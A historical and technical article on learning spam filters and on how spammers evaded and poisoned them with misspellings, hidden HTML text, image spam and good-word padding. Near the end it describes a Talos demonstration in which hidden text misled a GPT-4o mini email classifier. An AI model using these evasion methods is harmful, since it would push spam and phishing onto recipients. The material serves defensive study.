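# How spammers evaded and poisoned learning spam filters, and how the filters were hardened

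## Spam filters that learn from labelled mail, 1998 to 2003

A spam filter separates unwanted bulk email (spam) from legitimate email, which filter developers call ham. The earliest filters applied rules written by people. From about 2002, filters that learned from examples spread quickly. A user or administrator marked old messages as spam or ham, and the program worked out which words indicated each. Spammers had money at stake, so they responded, first by changing the wording of their messages and later by trying to corrupt the examples. This exchange has gone on for more than two decades, making spam filtering one of the longest-running cases of machine learning used against people who adapt to it.

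### From sending server to inbox

The sender's mail program, or a spammer's bulk-mailing software, passes an email to a sending server. That server looks up which machine accepts mail for the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), connects to it, announces a sender and a recipient, and transmits the message. The receiving server can refuse the connection, reject the message, or accept it and put it in the inbox or a spam folder. Around 2003, many people downloaded their mail to their own computers, so a filter could run there as well as on the server.

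Each stage exposes different evidence. The connection reveals the numeric internet address of the sending machine before any text arrives. The headers come next. These lines at the top of a message give its sender, recipient, subject and date, and every server along the way adds a "Received" line. A spammer can forge most headers, but not the line that the recipient's own server adds. The body follows, written as plain text or in HTML, the markup language of web pages. It usually contains a link, because the spammer has to send interested readers somewhere. In *A Plan for Spam*, the essay that made learning filters popular, Paul Graham (2002) estimated that about 95% of spam included a web address.

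A learning filter splits each message into tokens. A token is usually a word, but it can also be a piece of a header or of a web address, and where it occurs matters. In Graham (2003), *Better Bayesian Filtering*, the word "free" had a spam probability of 98% in a subject line but only 65% in the body. The volunteers who wrote SpamBayes, an open-source Python filter, at first ignored headers because their ham came from a mailing list and their spam from somewhere else, so the headers would have revealed the source of each test message. They worked harder on the body instead, and special treatment of web addresses halved the false negative rate, according to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*. In later tests, filters that used only the body or only the headers were very good, and filters that used both were the best.

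### Why losing a real message costs more

A false negative is spam that the filter treats as ham, and the reader can delete it in a second or so. A false positive is ham that the filter treats as spam. It may be a job offer or a message from an old friend with a new address, and the recipient may never learn that it existed. Graham judged false positives to be an order of magnitude worse for most users. He also noticed that they become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop checking a spam folder that is nearly always right.

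A filter that estimates probabilities can take this difference into account. Suppose losing a ham message is L times as bad as reading a spam. Blocking a message then reduces the expected harm only when the odds that it is spam are better than L to 1. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, blocked a message only if its spam probability exceeded 99.9%, which treats one lost ham message as about a thousand times as bad as one spam in the inbox. Graham's cutoff was 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. He thought the exact figure mattered little because his filter gave few messages a score near the middle.

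### The trouble with keyword rules

A spam filter can be built from hand-written rules that look for common features of spam. Graham found that a rule checking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. He then spent about six months adding similar rules, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each tightening blocked more legitimate mail. According to *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*, a 2003 article in the trade magazine MCPmag, such rules failed because words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe" also occur in legitimate mail, and because spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra".

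Sahami and colleagues, at Stanford and Microsoft Research, had made a more general case against rules four years before Graham's essay. They argued that rules written by users require skilled users, who must keep revising them as spam changes. A simple rule also returns only yes or no, without the degree of confidence needed to weigh losing a ham message against letting spam through. They proposed a filter that learns from a user's own sorted mail.

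Their main test used 1,789 messages, of which 1,578 were junk. They trained the filter on the oldest 1,538 and tested it on the 251 that arrived later. When the filter used only words, 97.1% of the messages it called junk were junk, and it caught 94.3% of all the junk. Adding about 35 hand-picked phrases hardly changed these figures. Adding about 20 other features, such as the type of domain the sender wrote from and the share of odd characters in the subject line, raised them to 100% and 98.3%. Human knowledge of spam was therefore still useful when the filter learned from data how much weight to give each clue.

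The filter did worse in a trial on one user's live mail. It learned from 2,593 of the user's messages and then sorted the 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Sahami and colleagues looked at the three and were not worried, because one was a spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment and the other two were news stories of little interest to the user. Even so, many users would not accept having 1.7% of their legitimate mail blocked.

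Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented another filter at the same 1998 conference. It caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, and Graham thought such numbers explained why so few people had taken up the idea. His own filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked none of about 4,000 legitimate messages. He did not rerun their experiment, but he guessed at several reasons for the gap. Pantel and Lin had trained on only 160 spams and 466 other messages, and they ignored headers. They also used every token in a message, where Graham used only the fifteen most informative, and they did nothing to bias the filter against false positives, whereas he counted every occurrence of a token in ham twice. Graham's figures came from one person's mail, and in his *Plan for Spam FAQ* he worried that this mail was unusually easy to sort because it was full of programming terms. By January 2003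 he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, and he did not trust that number either.

The good results quickly led others to build statistical filters. By December 2002 Graham (2002) had counted more than 30, including one from Apple and one from Microsoft's MSN. Several of the best known were free, and anyone, including spammers, could inspect their code. SpamBayes began in August 2002, within days of the essay. Bogofilter worked similarly and was fast. POPFile, by John Graham-Cumming, filtered mail as the user downloaded it and ran on Windows, Mac and Linux (;login:, *2003 MIT Spam Conference*, 2003). SpamAssassin, which dates from 2001, instead ran a large set of hand-written tests, gave each a positive or negative score, and compared the total with a threshold. Its developers later added a learning component as one of the tests.

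### Naive Bayes as a sum of weights

Most of these programs were Bayesian filters, which score a message by combining, token by token, how often each token occurred in past spam and past ham. The simplest version is called naive Bayes. Write X for the tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ in a message. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, gives

P(spam | X) / P(ham | X) = [P(spam) / P(ham)] × [P(X | spam) / P(X | ham)]

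The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the ratio of spam to ham in the mail as a whole. Nobody can measure the second factor directly, since almost every message is a combination of words that has never occurred before. The "naive" step is to assume that within spam, and likewise within ham, each token turns up independently of the others. The second factor then breaks into a product with one ratio per token, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

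log odds = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | ham)]

Each term in the sum is a fixed weight for one token. Lowd and Meek point out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that the filter therefore reduces to a list of weights and a threshold. Weights are positive for tokens more common in spam and negative for those more common in ham. The filter blocks a message when the total passes the threshold.

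For example, a message might contain three tokens: one 8 times as common in spam as in ham, one 4 times as common in spam, and one 5 times as common in ham. If spam and ham are equally common overall, the odds that the message is spam are 8 × 4 ÷ 5, or 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.86. In base-2 logarithms, the tokens' weights are 3, 2 and −2.32, which add up to 2.68. Graham's cutoff of 0.9 corresponds to a total of 3.17, so this message reaches the inbox. Without the third token, the total would be 5, the odds 32 to 1 and the probability 0.97, so the filter would block the message.

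The algebra shows that Graham's filter and SpamAssassin both add up points and compare the total with a limit. They are therefore more alike than Graham implied when he complained that nobody knew what a SpamAssassin score meant, whereas a probability has a definite meaning. They differ in where the points come from. Graham's program derived its points from counts, and found that "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. A person writing rules would probably not have thought of it.

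The independence assumption is false. A message that contains "sex" is more likely than others to contain "sexy", but naive Bayes counts the two as separate pieces of evidence. Graham's tables gave the words spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, which combine to 99.97%. His formula also assumed that spam and ham are equally common. Tim Peters, a Python developer who later led much of the work on SpamBayes, showed in a mailing-list message that the formula matches naive Bayes only in that case, and suspected that Graham double-counted ham to make up for this (Peters, 2002). Graham said a few months later that the share of spam in his mail varied so much from hour to hour that a prior was of no use to him.

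### How SpamBayes scores a message

A worse practical problem was that Graham's method of combining probabilities gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, including the ones it got wrong. The SpamBayes developers wanted a filter that could mark messages as uncertain, and they found the mathematics in the work of Gary Robinson, who described his changes to Graham's method in the *Linux Journal* in 2003. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, gives the finished method in full.

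The filter starts with four counts: the number of spam messages N_S and ham messages N_H in the training mail, and the numbers N_S(w) and N_H(w) of each that contain the token w. The raw score of the token is

P_S(w) = N_H N_S(w) / [N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)]

A token's score is the share of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains it. In a December example from Graham, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 ham messages, so the shares are 0.2 and 0.006, and the score is 0.971.

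Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens. A word that has occurred in a single spam and nowhere else gets a score of 1, as though it could never occur in ham. The remedy in Robinson, *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, is to mix the raw score with a prior guess x, which has the strength of s imaginary messages:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))] x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))] P_S(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token. With Robinson's suggested starting values, s = 1 and x = 0.5, a token found in one spam and no ham scores 0.75, and one found in ten spams and no ham scores 0.95. A token that is not in the training mail scores 0.5.

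To combine the scores of the most significant tokens, Robinson borrowed a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate experiments. For n tokens, multiply the scores together, take the natural logarithm and multiply by −2. If the scores were merely random, the result would follow a known curve, the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, so the filter can work out how surprising it is. SpamBayes does this twice:

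H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

In these formulas χ²₂ₙ stands for the cumulative probability under that curve. H approaches 0 when a message contains strong ham tokens, and S approaches 0 when it contains strong spam tokens. The final score I is therefore near 1 for clear spam and near 0 for clear ham. By default SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

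The gain shows up in messages with strong evidence on both sides, such as a spam that one friend forwards to another with a comment. H and S are then both tiny, and I comes out near 0.5 even if one is thousands of times smaller than the other. Naive Bayes would give a near-certain result because it depends only on their ratio. The earlier three-token message shows the same effect on a small scale. If each token is common enough that smoothing doesn't matter, the two spam tokens alone give I = 0.92, which SpamBayes classifies as spam. Adding the ham token lowers I to 0.70, which it classifies as unsure.

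Peters (2002), in *spamprob combining*, tested the method on 20,000 ham and 14,000 spam messages and got 3 false positives and 11 false negatives. The scheme it replaced had produced 2 and 11, so the new one was no more accurate by that count. However, it did not need the very delicately placed cutoff that the old scheme did, and Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, wrote that it rated the "spectacular failures" of Bayesian combining as solidly unsure.

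An unsure label still leaves work for the user, who has to either check a separate folder or read the spam among the unsure messages in the inbox, depending on where the mail program puts them. Nelson and colleagues considered ham in the unsure category nearly as bad as a false positive, and a filter that labelled everything unsure would save no time. They also noted that SpamBayes, Bogofilter and the learning part of SpamAssassin share the same underlying algorithm, so a weakness in one was likely to exist in the others.

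### Two ways to attack, and Graham's defence

A spammer can try to get past a filter that uses token weights by changing either the message or the weights. Changing the message to get it past an unchanged filter is called evasion. In the three-token example, the spammer could disguise one of the two spam tokens or add another token that is common in ham.

Poisoning means changing what the filter learns by influencing its training data. Spammers can do this because the mail they send becomes part of that data. Graham wanted every mail program to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and to learn from each press. Suppose a token occurs in 50 of 1,000 ham messages and 10 of 1,000 spams, so it is 5 times as common in ham. An attacker sends 40 more spams that contain it, and the user marks them as spam. The token now occurs in 50 of 1,040 spams, about the same rate as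 in ham, and its weight falls almost to zero. A later legitimate message that depended on that token is now more likely to be classed as spam, even though the user labelled every message correctly.

In 2002 the pressing worry was evasion. Graham wrote that a filter designer should be able to say how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how the filter worked. His fullest answer, in the December article, was that spammers could get past a statistical filter only by using fewer bad words or more innocent ones. Misspelling the bad words would not help for long, since the filter would soon learn "Freee" as well. Padding a message with random words would not help either, because only the fifteen most telling tokens counted, and a neutral word such as "onion" could never displace "viagra" from that list. The spammer needed words strongly associated with the recipient's own legitimate mail,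 which were the names of friends and family and the terms of the recipient's work. For Graham, "Lisp", the programming language, worked almost as a password. These words were different for everyone, and the spammer had no way to find them out.

If this was right, spammers could only make their pitches vaguer, and Graham expected that to hurt their response rates and drive many of them out of business. *Better Bayesian Filtering* added a point about feedback by comparing the spammer to a programmer. A spammer facing one shared filter can keep a copy on the desktop and adjust a message until it passes, but if every user has a different filter, each adjustment needs a test mailing.

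The argument is sound if two assumptions hold, but he had shown neither. The first is that the useful innocent words are mostly personal. His own examples only partly support this. One spam got past his filter partly because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris", a friend's surname, all of which the sender had included by luck. But it also benefited from "quite" (spam probability 0.03), "various" (0.06) and "difficult" (0.07), and elsewhere he lists "though", "tonight" and "apparently" as signs of innocence. Anyone who writes English can guess words like these. From 2004, experimenters began to test how much such guesses would help a spammer.

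The argument also depends on each user having a filter trained on their own mail. Graham was pessimistic about filters that served a whole network, but he urged AOL and Microsoft to start their customers off with a filter built from everybody's mail because he did not expect the people who respond to spam to train their own. Lack of data was another obstacle. Lowd and Meek had 500,000 training messages, labelled up to May 2004 by volunteers at Microsoft's Hotmail service, but relatively few came from any one person, so they trained a single filter for everyone.

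## Disguised words, hidden text and image spam, from 2002

Graham expected filters to learn misspelled words quickly, but spammers were already doing more than misspelling words. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2003, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, described tricks that left the displayed message readable but changed the text a filter extracted from it. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reported his examples, and variants of several still appear in spam.

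### How disguises break the tokenizer

A filter's tokenizer cuts a message into tokens by fixed rules. In CRM114, a free filtering program first released to the public in 2001, a token is by default any run of printable characters between white space, so "Vi*gra" is one token, unrelated to "Viagra". A tokenizer that also splits at punctuation produces "Vi" and "gra" instead. Under either rule, "V i a g r a" becomes six one-letter tokens. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) described the underlying weakness: a token filter has no measure of similarity between tokens, so nothing it learns about one spelling carries over to another.

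HTML gives spammers more ways to disguise a message, because the source need not match what the reader sees. In the example that most impressed Graham-Cumming, the words ran vertically in the source, and a table put them back in line on the screen. Other messages contained innocent text in white on a white background. Some had a harmless plain-text version for the filter and an HTML version for the reader, and some used a script to write the pitch only after the message had loaded.

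Email standards let a sender encode text or files in a restricted set of characters for transport, and the recipient's mail program decodes them. A filter that skips the decoding gets a long string with none of the original words in it.

Spammers add random strings to get past another kind of defence, which keeps fingerprints of known spam. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a text. Identical copies have the same fingerprint, but changing one character usually gives a completely different one, so a few random characters in each copy prevent an exact match. Random strings have little effect on a Bayesian filter such as SpamBayes, which treats an unknown string as neutral.

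In 2004 Wittel and Wu, of the University of California, Davis, sorted these methods into four classes in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. "Tokenization" splits or modifies the telling features of a message, for instance with spaces or layout tricks. "Obfuscation" hides the contents by encoding, letter substitution or other means. A "weak statistical" attack adds random material, such as dictionary words or fake HTML tags, and a "strong statistical" attack adds material chosen by an educated guess, sometimes with feedback about which messages got through. The four classes did not include adding random characters to defeat fingerprinting, or sending spam so short that a filter has almost nothing to score.

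Tokenization and obfuscation have much the same effect on a Bayesian filter, since both deprive it of tokens with positive weights. Statistical attacks leave those tokens in place and add other words to try to outweigh them. Wittel and Wu's own experiment tested this kind of attack.

### Why a disguise can backfire

Wittel and Wu thought most of the simpler attacks failed because they added material that hardly ever occurs in legitimate mail. For example, suppose a filter using the SpamBayes formula is trained on 1,000 spams and 1,000 ham messages, and "viagra" occurs in 100 of the spams and 2 of the ham messages. The word's smoothed score is 0.976. A new spelling, "v1agra", starts at 0.5, which helps the first message that uses it. After the user marks one such message as spam, the score rises to 0.75. After 20 it matches the score of the ordinary spelling, and after 50 it reaches 0.990.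 The disguised spelling becomes stronger evidence of spam because doctors, pharmacists and joking friends use only the ordinary one.

Spammers can get round this by never using the same spelling twice. Bratko cited a count of about 1.3 × 10²¹ legible ways to write "Viagra", far more than any filter could learn one at a time. However, a new spelling removes only one piece of evidence. The filter can still use the headers, the web address and the rest of the wording, and disguising all the suspicious words makes the pitch harder to read.

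Bratko interpreted the same facts differently. He admitted that the success of disguises was hard to measure, but argued that spammers would not use them so widely if they achieved nothing. Neither side had figures from live mail. They could both be right, because many recipients in those years had keyword filters or filters that nobody retrained, and a disguise that failed against a well-maintained Bayesian filter could still get past these.

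### Filtering what the reader sees

Graham-Cumming advised filtering the message as displayed. Such a filter first renders the message, working out the layout and colours as a mail program would, and then tokenizes only the visible text. This puts vertical letters back into words and removes white-on-white text. He also wanted filters to decode scripts and to check that the two versions of a two-part message matched. Someone in the audience suggested blocking scripts altogether.

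Rendering a message can lose evidence contained in its HTML source. Graham's filter had learned from the HTML code for bright red, and a filter that tokenizes only visible words loses such clues unless it records them separately. Rendering also works only if the filter extracts the same text that the mail program displays.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) recalled that "a few years back" a spammer exploited a mismatch of this kind in Gmail. When the same attachment part appeared several times in one message, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer put many reputable domains in an earlier copy, where the classifier could process them but the recipient could not see them. Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, called this a variation on keyword stuffing. He did not say how much of the spam got through. The method closely resembles the two-part messages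 of 2003, except that it depended on a quirk of Gmail, which the spammer could find by sending mail to their own account.

### Phrases instead of single words

CRM114 dealt with disguised words by using more than one word at a time, a technique called sparse binary polynomial hashing. Its creator, William Yerazunis, presented the technique on 17 January 2003, according to *MIT Spam Conference 2003* (2003), a notice from his employer, Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL).

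The program moves a window of five words along the text. At each position it takes the first word and either keeps or skips each of the next four, which gives 2⁴ = 16 features. For "buy cheap pills online now", these include "buy cheap", "buy (skip) pills" and the full phrase. The program turns each feature into a 64-bit number and looks up how often it has occurred in spam and in ham. If a spammer respells "pills", the eight features without that word are unaffected. Spacing out the letters of a word can make spam easier to detect than leaving the word alone, because five single letters in a row fill a window and form a phrase that almost never occurs in ham.

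No single feature counts for much. Assis, Yerazunis and colleagues, in *CRM114 versus Mr. X*, gave the score of a feature, before weighting, as

P = 0.5 + (occurrences in class − occurrences outside it) / [16 × (total occurrences + 1)]

A feature that has occurred ten times in spam and never in ham therefore scores 0.557, whereas SpamBayes would give 0.95 to a token found in ten spams. The verdict depends on thousands of small contributions, so a disguise has to disturb many of them to change the result.

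Later versions kept only four features per window, pairing the first word with each of the other four. Assis and colleagues found this faster and more accurate. They tested it at the 2005 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation organized by the US standards institute NIST, where 44 filter configurations processed the same mail. On a collection of 39,000 ham messages and 53,000 spams, one CRM114 configuration missed 0.23% of spam at a threshold that blocked 1% of ham, the best result of any entry. Few users would tolerate losing 1% of their legitimate mail, but the developers disputed the usual view that false positives are worse than missed spam. They argued that one phishing message (a fraudulent request for passwords or payment details) could harm a trusting recipient as much as a lost bank notice.

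CRM114 did this without rendering HTML or decoding anything, so Graham-Cumming's advice was not the only approach that worked, at least for the spam of that period. The raw text of a disguised message often has patterns that ham lacks, and a filter can learn them directly. But nobody had written the test spam to get past CRM114, so the test did not measure how well the filter would have worked against spammers who had studied it.

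### Filters that compress mail

A filter can also avoid tokenization errors by not using tokens. Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006), in *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*, treated each message as a sequence of characters or bits and used data compression to classify it. A compression program saves space by giving short codes to probable characters and long codes to improbable ones, so a program trained on spam compresses new spam well. The filter trains one model on spam and another on ham, and chooses the class whose model would produce the shorter file.

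Each model estimates the probability of a character from the k characters before it:

p(x) ≈ Π p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋ₖ … xᵢ₋₁)

The length of the compressed message in bits is −log₂ p(x). If a 1,000-character message averages 2 bits per character under the spam model and 3 under the ham model, its compressed length is 2,000 bits under the spam model and 3,000 under the ham model, so the filter classifies it as spam.

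One of their two methods, prediction by partial matching (PPM), predicted each character from up to six preceding ones. It uses the longest matching context in the training text and falls back on shorter ones when the next character has not followed that context before. In "v1agra", the unexpected digit may take extra bits to encode, but the letters after it soon match familiar contexts again. Bratko reported that the filter easily recognized typical character substitutions and disguised web addresses. The other method, dynamic Markov compression (DMC), works on individual bits and builds longer contexts as it processes more data.

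Bratko and colleagues also let the models keep learning from a message as they classified it, so that a repeated pattern counted for less each time. In all six trials, this reduced the chance that a random ham message would get a more spam-like score than a random spam message. In the best case, the chance fell from 0.35% to 0.15%.

They then compared both methods with free filters, using mail in the order it arrived. The table shows the share of spam each filter missed when its threshold blocked 0.1% of ham.

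| Filter | TREC public (92,189 messages) | One user's mail (49,086) | SpamAssassin collection (6,033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | 1.17% | 5.08% | 48.86% |
| PPM | 1.78% | 9.72% | 38.67% |
| SpamAssassin | 2.56% | 6.19% | 24.77% |
| Bogofilter | 3.41% | 3.90% | 57.67% |
| CRM114 | 4.52% | 9.65% | 57.82% |
| SpamBayes | 6.92% | 6.51% | 92.73% |

The compression methods were clearly best on the largest collection. On the others, Bogofilter or SpamAssassin did better at this threshold, though DMC or PPM still ranked messages best overall. The last column is weak evidence because 0.1% of the ham in that collection is only about four messages. The comparison also somewhat understates CRM114's performance, since its first two figures come from a configuration that made ranking errors 0.122% of the time on the TREC mail. Another CRM114 configuration made them 0.042% of the time, compared with 0.013%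 for DMC.

To imitate disguised words, Bratko and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters in the subject and body of every message in the SpamAssassin collection. With 20% of the characters changed, the text was practically illegible, yet the compression filters still performed respectably. Their advantage over Bogofilter was largest when the filters saw no headers except the subject. The test only roughly imitated what spammers do. It was harder than real life because ham was altered as well as spam, so the filters could not treat the noise as evidence of spam. On the other hand, the noise was random, while a spammer disguises only the words that matter most.

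Memory was the main practical obstacle. The PPM filter used about 800 megabytes and the DMC filter up to 2 gigabytes, at a time when people ran spam filters on ordinary home computers. Bratko thought that any disguise would only make spam easier to recognize, but in their longer paper he and his colleagues were more cautious and expected spammers to react if such filters came into use.

### Spam in pictures

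Image spam put the pitch in a picture, which left a text filter with the headers, some markup and perhaps a web address. Graham-Cumming had already described messages containing only an image in 2003, and they became common in about 2006 and 2007. Filters that worked on characters were also affected. The PPM filter, for example, discarded every attachment that was not text.

Filters can use text recognition to convert the picture back into letters. This takes much more computing than splitting text into words, and it may misread speckled or tilted letters that a person can still read. Bratko and colleagues suggested compression models for such error-ridden text but did not test them on it. A filter can also use properties of the image itself, such as its dimensions and colours, but newsletters and photographs share many of those properties.

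Pictures have drawbacks for the spammer too. They make each message larger, and the spammer has to vary them because identical copies are easy to fingerprint. Spammers still send image-only messages. In 2025 Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, still recommended checking how messages look as a defence against image-based threats.

### Google's encoder for misspelled words

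By the 2020s large mail services were using neural networks, which need text converted into numbers. The usual tokenizers first divide words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A misspelling changes these pieces, much as it changed the tokens of 2003. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented an encoder that Google had built to cope with such misspellings.

RETVec has no vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes the Unicode number of each as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 digits per word. A small neural network reduces these to 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages, along with copies containing up to four typing errors, to produce similar numbers for versions of the same word. "Viagra" and "v1agra" should therefore get similar numbers, and what a classifier learns about one should largely carry over to the other.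 The encoder performed worst on words with missing letters.

In a test on news articles, three automatic attacks altered characters until a classifier chose the wrong topic. They succeeded 71.3% of the time when the classifier used SentencePiece, a common tokenizer, and 44.8% of the time when it used RETVec. Removing RETVec's small network, which was trained on misspellings, raised the figure only to 45.6%, so nearly all of the gain in this test came from encoding characters directly.

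Google also replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a version of one of its spam classifiers and tested it on internal mail data. Google (2023) announced that this had improved the spam detection rate by 38%, but in the paper, 38% is the share of spam missed by the old version that RETVec caught, at a false positive rate of 0.80%. The share of all spam caught rose by about 0.51%. These figures imply that the old version missed roughly 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. Google also reported 19.4% fewer false positives and an 83% reduction in the model's use of Google's machine-learning chips. Outsiders cannot check these results because the mail is private.

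A simpler approach is to repair the text before classifying it. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, ran messages through a spelling corrector and a program that separates words run together. Their filter learned from phishing mail of 2005 to 2014 and was 94.26% accurate on a later set. A filter that called every message in that set legitimate would have been 83% accurate. All the legitimate mail came from one company, Enron, and dated from 2002 or earlier, so the filter may partly have learned to recognize Enron's mail. Correction also erases the odd spellings that a Bayesian filter would have learned to treat as signs of spam.

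### Hidden text in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Cisco Talos reported an increase in "hidden text salting", which means adding irrelevant content that the recipient cannot see. A later Talos report covered monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. Senders hid text using the style rules that control the appearance of HTML, for example by making the text tiny or transparent. They hid it most often in the body of the message. Some put invisible characters between the letters of a brand name, as in a phishing message made to look as if it came from the security company Norton LifeLock. Another message, in English, contained hidden French words that confused the language detection in Microsoft's mail filter.

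For about a month in mid-2025, Cisco's Talos group counted common techniques for hiding text in messages that customers had reclassified, and found them far more often in spam than in ham. Those messages are not a random sample of email, and Cisco sells a filter that looks for these techniques. Ham also contains hidden elements, such as alternative layouts for phones, so a filter cannot simply block every message that has them. Talos recommended treating hidden text as a warning sign and then removing it before further analysis, because a filter that only renders the message loses that evidence.

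Classifiers built on language models have the same weakness if they process the raw source. When Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the full HTML of a phishing message, the model labelled it a request for action. Adding a little hidden text changed the label to scheduling a meeting. This was Talos's own demonstration, and it did not report that spammers had fooled a working filter this way.

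Microsoft (2026) described another form of invisible text in email, which uses largely abandoned Unicode characters meant for labelling languages. Most fonts don't display them, but software that receives the message still processes them. They rarely appear in ordinary mail except in a few flag emoji, so a filter can treat a long run of them as a sign of concealment.

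## Padding spam with innocent words, 2003 to 2008

A spammer can leave the incriminating words in a message undisguised and add words that the filter associates with ham. Researchers came to call this a good-word attack. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, had argued that it would fail because the most innocent words differed for every recipient.

Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, described spam padded with random dictionary words and spam with a passage from a book or news article attached. His filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. Most of the random words had never occurred in his mail, so they scored close to neutral. The attached articles resembled neither spam nor his own mail. Random sender names made filtering easier, because none of his legitimate mail from strangers had so far come from anyone with a name like Krystal or Louella. These results came from one person's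 inbox, and Graham warned that spammers might find better padding.

### Random words and 10,000 test messages

John Graham-Cumming presented the results of two attacks on his own filter, POPFile, at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004 and later summarized them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). The first attack was passive, meaning that the spammer guesses without feedback. He added random words to a short spam, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the modified messages.

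In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and learns which ones the filter blocked. Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). He detected deliveries with a web bug, a remote image that the mail program fetches when it displays the message. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on the padding in the copies that got through, and found a small set of words that could get a spam past his own filter. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a participant in the *spam classification breaker* discussion on a Python mailing list guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference there.

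Graham-Cumming considered the active attack impractical. It took 10,000 messages to learn the weaknesses of one inbox, and the spammer would have received no feedback if the mail program did not load remote images.

### Common words against SpamBayes and CRM114

Wittel and Wu tested padding on two other filters later in 2004. They trained SpamBayes and CRM114 on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages from public collections. They then took one very short spam advertising a spyware remover and added between 10 and 400 words to it, chosen either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words. They made 1,000 versions at each length.

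CRM114 caught every version. Adding common words even tended to raise its spam score, perhaps because some of the resulting word sequences resembled spam. SpamBayes did much worse, as the table of its verdicts shows.

| Words added | Random words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
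| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming concluded that the attack worked against SpamBayes with 100 random words or 50 common ones, but at those lengths SpamBayes labelled nearly all the messages unsure. Getting most of them labelled ham took 100 common words or more than 200 random ones. Training SpamBayes on the original, unpadded spam helped only a little. With 100 common words added, 735 of the 1,000 versions still passed as ham.

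Critics objected that the test message had hardly any headers, as Graham-Cumming also reported. It had a sender and a subject line, but real mail also lists the servers it passed through and other details that Bayesian filters use heavily. Padding the body does not change these headers, so the test probably made SpamBayes look weaker than it was. Wittel and Wu were surprised that random words worked, given Graham-Cumming's result, and suggested that the training mail or the scoring method might explain the difference. They also called for larger tests.

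### How Lowd and Meek measured vulnerability

Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test in 2005, with the filter they had trained on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users. They tested it on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May 2004. The filter had weights for nearly 290,000 features, mostly words from the subject and body, and some based on the headers.

They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, a method now better known as logistic regression. This filter also gives each token a fixed weight, but it adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible, so it can account for words that tend to occur together.

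Lowd and Meek set both thresholds to block 10% of ham. No user would accept that rate, but they attributed part of it to volunteers who had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam was. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were more vulnerable. This makes sense because a filter that blocks less ham needs a higher threshold, so a blocked spam message's score doesn't have to drop as far for it to get through. Filters in real use are set to block far less ham than that, so the published figures may understate how easily padding would have worked on them.

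To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that spam's score 1% of the way to the threshold, and adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

When not under attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But its most innocent token had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a single word could move the median spam almost two-thirds of the way to being classified as legitimate. The maximum entropy filter relied more heavily on its best evidence, much of which was words that anyone could type.

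### Guessing without feedback

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. The words had positive weights on average, so adding 132 of them moved a message one unit further toward spam under naive Bayes. The same shift took 555 words under the maximum entropy filter. Most email was spam by then, and much of that spam already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to come from a spammer than from a legitimate sender.

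Lowd and Meek next tried the most frequent words in four bodies of ordinary English: 1987 Reuters news articles, written British English, spoken British English, and 1992 posts to Usenet discussion groups. These words were only slightly more typical of ham, because spam uses them too. Getting the median spam past the filter took between 845 and 2,110 words, depending on the source.

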